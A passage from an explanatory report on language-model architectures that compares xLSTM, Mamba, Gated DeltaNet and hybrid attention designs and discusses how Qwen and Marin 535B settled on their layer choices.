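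The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, across almost five orders of magnitude. The loss curves of the two models were almost parallel, whereas the classic LSTM had fallen further behind the transformer as compute grew. For models trained on 22 tokens per parameter, total loss fell with the 0.050 power of compute for transformers and the 0.047 power for xLSTMs, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 and 10 per cent respectively. The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at every ratio of tokens to parameters for which Beck and colleagues fitted both.

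Most of the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute per token. When Beck and colleagues picked the best model for each compute budget, both designs fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters, and they trained on similar amounts of text. An xLSTM therefore predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size, but it used less compute to mix tokens, so the same budget allowed a larger model. When the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became much smaller, while the best xLSTM shrank only a little.

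If this explanation is right, the advantage depends on the shape of the model. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, comparing tokens across a context of 8,192 adds two thirds to the computation in a transformer of width 1,024 but only a sixth at width 4,096, which is typical of 7-billion-parameter models. At a fixed context length, the xLSTM's saving should therefore shrink as models get wider. That would fit the transformer's slightly steeper curve, although the difference between the exponents is too small to be sure.

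There are several reasons to be cautious about the result:

- Beck and colleagues counted operations in training, not hours. The two can differ a lot. Marin, an open project that trains large language models in public, changed from dense models to a mixture of experts, and the operation count predicted a 6.7-fold speed-up. As Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports, the chips delivered 3.6-fold.
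- They measured loss and did not test the models on tasks.
- Their transformers used full attention in every layer. Developers of long-context models now often use cheaper kinds, which would narrow the gap.
- Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. One of them is Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM. Both designs also used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM.

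However, the transformers do not seem to have been badly trained. Their best size grew with the 0.575 power of compute, close to the 0.571 that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reported for a similar set-up. Beck and colleagues also timed both designs on a single GPU. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTMs produced their first token 30 to 50 per cent sooner than transformers of the same size, and the largest xLSTM produced each later token faster than the smallest transformer.

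### What a model loses without attention

Even if the xLSTM predicts text as well as a transformer of the same size, one reason to keep attention is that average loss is a poor measure of how well a model can look up a particular earlier token.

Moudgil and colleagues, mostly at Apple, distilled the billion-parameter Pythia into a model without attention in two stages. They first replaced each softmax attention layer with a linear one, in which a small network φ learned features of the queries and keys so that φ(q) · φ(k) could replace the exponential of q · k in the softmax. They trained φ on 1 billion tokens to match the original layers' outputs. They then converted the linear attention layers to Mamba-2 layers and trained the model on next-token prediction for another 9 billion tokens. Converting Pythia directly to Mamba, without the first stage, gave a perplexity above 100.

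The finished model had a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for Pythia. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 32.7 per cent against Pythia's 42.1. The target word appears earlier in about 80 per cent of LAMBADA's passages, so a model that can copy from the context has a large advantage. The finished model also trailed Pythia by about five points on two other tests and did about as well on several more.

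Some of the gap may come from short training, since the model's LAMBADA score was still rising, from 27.2 after 1 billion tokens to 32.7 after 10 billion. Pythia had trained on 300 billion tokens. The near-tie in perplexity may also overstate the new model's ability, because perplexity was measured on text from the same web collection that the model had just trained on.

Models trained from scratch have the same weakness. Li and colleagues, at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a Gated DeltaNet model on the same 100 billion tokens. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters. On seven tests of language and common sense, the two models without attention matched or slightly beat the transformer. They did much worse at extracting facts from documents, and worse still at finding a planted item in irrelevant text.

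| Model | Language tests | Facts from documents | Planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.6 | 42.6 | 94.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 56.6 | 32.8 | 57.2 |
| Oryx: Mamba-2 for the context, attention for the answer | – | 43.9 | 85.1 |
| Oryx: Gated DeltaNet for the context, attention for the answer | – | 41.4 | 97.5 |

The last two rows are for Oryx, a research model that Li and colleagues built to switch between attention and a linear-time layer at any token. Each layer keeps an attention cache and a fixed-size state, and updates both with the same keys and values. The two modes share more than 90 per cent of their parameters, differing only in the queries and a few smaller parts. During training, Li and colleagues split each text into chunks of 128 tokens and randomly assigned about a quarter of the chunks to attention and the rest to the linear-time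 mode.

When Oryx processed a document in the linear-time mode and switched to attention for the question and answer, it did about as well as the transformer, although attention handled only the last 2.5 per cent of the tokens in the document tests. When it processed the document with attention and answered in the linear-time mode, it was no better at extracting facts than the models without attention. On planted items, the Gated DeltaNet version scored 87.1, well above the 57.2 of the separate Gated DeltaNet model, but it scored 80.8 even when it used the linear-time mode throughout. The Mamba-2 version scored only 36.7. Linear-time layers therefore seem to be weak mainly at retrieving exact items from the fixed-size state, and less at processing the text beforehand.

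Oryx saves computation but not memory, because it still needs the growing cache in case it switches. Li and colleagues also tested it only on texts of 2,000 tokens, too short for the computation attention requires to matter much. In Moudgil and colleagues' speed tests, Pythia was still faster than its replacement at 1,000 tokens, generating 1,313 tokens per second against 860. At 16,000 tokens, Pythia generated 100 tokens per second and its replacement generated 850.

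### Hybrid models in use

Most hybrid models decide in advance which layers use attention and which use a linear-time operation. Attention layers tend to be a small share of the total. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that Jamba uses attention in one layer out of eight, and that hybrids tested with Mamba-2 performed best when about 10 per cent of layers used attention.

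In Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, one layer in four has full attention, and the rest are Gated DeltaNet layers with a state of 128 × 128 numbers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models. Even the small Qwen3.5-2B, with 24 layers, is a hybrid of this kind, according to *TokenGate* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a successor with the same proportion of full-attention layers. It is a mixture of experts with 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token.

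Their report compares three smaller models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One had full attention in all 28 layers. The other two kept it in a quarter of the layers. In the rest, one used sliding windows, in which each token attends only to 128 tokens, and the other used Gated DeltaNet. All three trained on 480 billion tokens.

| Three quarters of the layers | Average of nine tests | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (EvalPlus) |
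|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Sliding windows | 51.2 | 45.5 | 52.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 53.8 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. This is surprising because most of the attention had been removed, and the Qwen Team warn that the comparison does not show which component caused the improvement. The gates and short convolutions in Gated DeltaNet layers might help by themselves. Based on experiments with much smaller models, *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) attributes about a quarter of Gated DeltaNet's advantage to such extra parameters and the rest to how it updates its state.

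The advantage disappeared as those small models got wider. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.79 lower than that of softmax attention at a width of 128 and 1.12 lower at 512, but 0.10 higher at 1,024. This fits the theory of built-in assumptions, because the assumptions should help most when the network has little capacity to learn for itself. The Qwen result, at a much larger size, is evidence against this, but the two are hard to compare because the Qwen models kept some full attention and the team reported only task scores.

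The Qwen Team kept attention in a quarter of the layers because, as Oryx's results suggest, no fixed-size state can reproduce exact lookup. They also found attention particularly important for long contexts. Late in training they replaced it with a sparse version, which uses only the 2,048 or so earlier tokens that a small scoring network rates most relevant. With a million tokens of context, this made attention 7.6 times as fast at processing a prompt. The computation still grows with the square of the length, because the scoring network compares every token with every earlier block of four, but each comparison takes much less computation.

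Sparse attention matched or beat full attention on most tests. On one test of retrieving items from long conversations, both scored above 90 per cent at 256,000 tokens, but at 512,000 tokens full attention fell to 31 per cent and sparse attention to 41 per cent. Attending to every token is evidently not enough to use a very long context well.

Designers also disagree about whether recurrence or attention should cover long distances. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a hybrid with no global attention. Its recurrent layers carry compressed information about distant tokens, while sliding-window attention compares nearby tokens exactly.

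### Marin 535B

Marin 535B, a mixture-of-experts model that finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, has no linear-time layers. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. Three out of four layers use attention over a window of 2,048 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole context. The network also applies short convolutions, four tokens wide, to the keys and to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Dial (2026) explains these choices in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

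The windows reduce the computation needed for long texts. Marin began training with a context of 4,000 tokens, where global attention in all 48 layers would have added about 5 per cent to the computation. It finished at 65,000 tokens, where global attention in every layer would have added more than 80 per cent. Using windows in three quarters of the layers reduces this to about 25 per cent. These estimates use Kaplan and colleagues' formula and Marin's width of 6,144.

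Windows and short convolutions both restore the preference for nearby tokens that the original transformer left out. The Qwen comparison suggests that windows need not reduce accuracy, since the model with sliding windows scored slightly higher on average than the one with full attention, although it did worse at mathematics. A linear-time layer has no table of comparisons to which the usual position encoding could apply, so, as *What Broke & Why* explains, it gets local order from a convolution over four tokens. Designers then added the same convolution to models that use only attention.

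The evidence that locality helps there is mixed. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, it clearly reduced the training text needed only in the trillion-token runs. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that adding short convolutions, gates and normalisation to their ordinary transformer, trained on 100 billion tokens, left its average accuracy on the language tests at 55.6. Locality may therefore save training text only in long runs. If so, it differs from convolution's assumptions about images, which helped most when data were scarce.

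### The incumbent's advantage

Dial's account is also unusually open about the risk of trying something new. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July and a December deadline, which left time for about 80 days of training and no second attempt. Two earlier mixture-of-experts models from the project had each finished within 1 per cent of the predicted loss, with no sudden spikes. This evidence of stability would not have applied to a substantially different design, so Dial required such a design to offer a larger advantage.

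Predictability matters a lot in such a run. The project publishes a forecast of the loss before each large run and then shows the training live. According to Hall, earlier experiments had given the project scaling laws that predicted the loss of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 per cent. Hall wrote in September that the big run was going "almost boringly well". A team that switches to a new design first has to repeat much of that experimental work. Dial also wanted a model with "similar inductive biases to the literature", so that later stages of training could draw on what other groups had learned.

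Small changes can cause unexpected trouble. In one test before launch, setting the token table's learning rate to 1.2 times the planned value raised the largest spike in the table's gradient from about 6 to about 60 times the typical size. Using the hardware efficiently is hard even with a familiar design. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports that the final run used 21.5 per cent of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity for useful work, after the team had tried several ways of dividing the experts between chips. Dial says this efficiency mattered more in the design than how fast the model learned from its data or how fast it would run afterwards.

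When the Qwen Team adopted a new design, its previous training settings no longer suited the model. The best batch size, meaning the number of tokens processed before each update, doubled from about 12.6 million to 25.2 million, and in a test run the old settings gave a loss of 1.577 instead of 1.570. A new design tested with the old design's settings can therefore look slightly worse than it is. Some faults also appeared only after pretraining. When the team removed the position encoding from the attention layers, pretraining results hardly changed, but after later training the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. Another change seemed to do almost no harm in pretraining but clearly reduced quality afterwards. Marin's global layers also have no position encoding, though its local layers do.

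Existing software also favours the transformer. Moudgil and colleagues chose Mamba-2 over the original Mamba, which has a more flexible update, partly because the standard code for the original did not support states of the size they needed. The Qwen Team wrote their own routine for Gated DeltaNet, which ran two to three times as fast as the existing one in the forward pass. Linear-time layers were therefore slow partly because less work had gone into their code, as Hooker's argument about the hardware lottery would suggest.

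These obstacles make the architecture harder to change, but a large developer can overcome them. The Qwen Team trained their new design at four times its best learning rate to provoke the kind of instability seen in very large runs. The previous generation's loss spiked frequently in this test, while the new design stayed stable. They then trained the full model, in which a quarter of the layers use attention, without any loss spikes.
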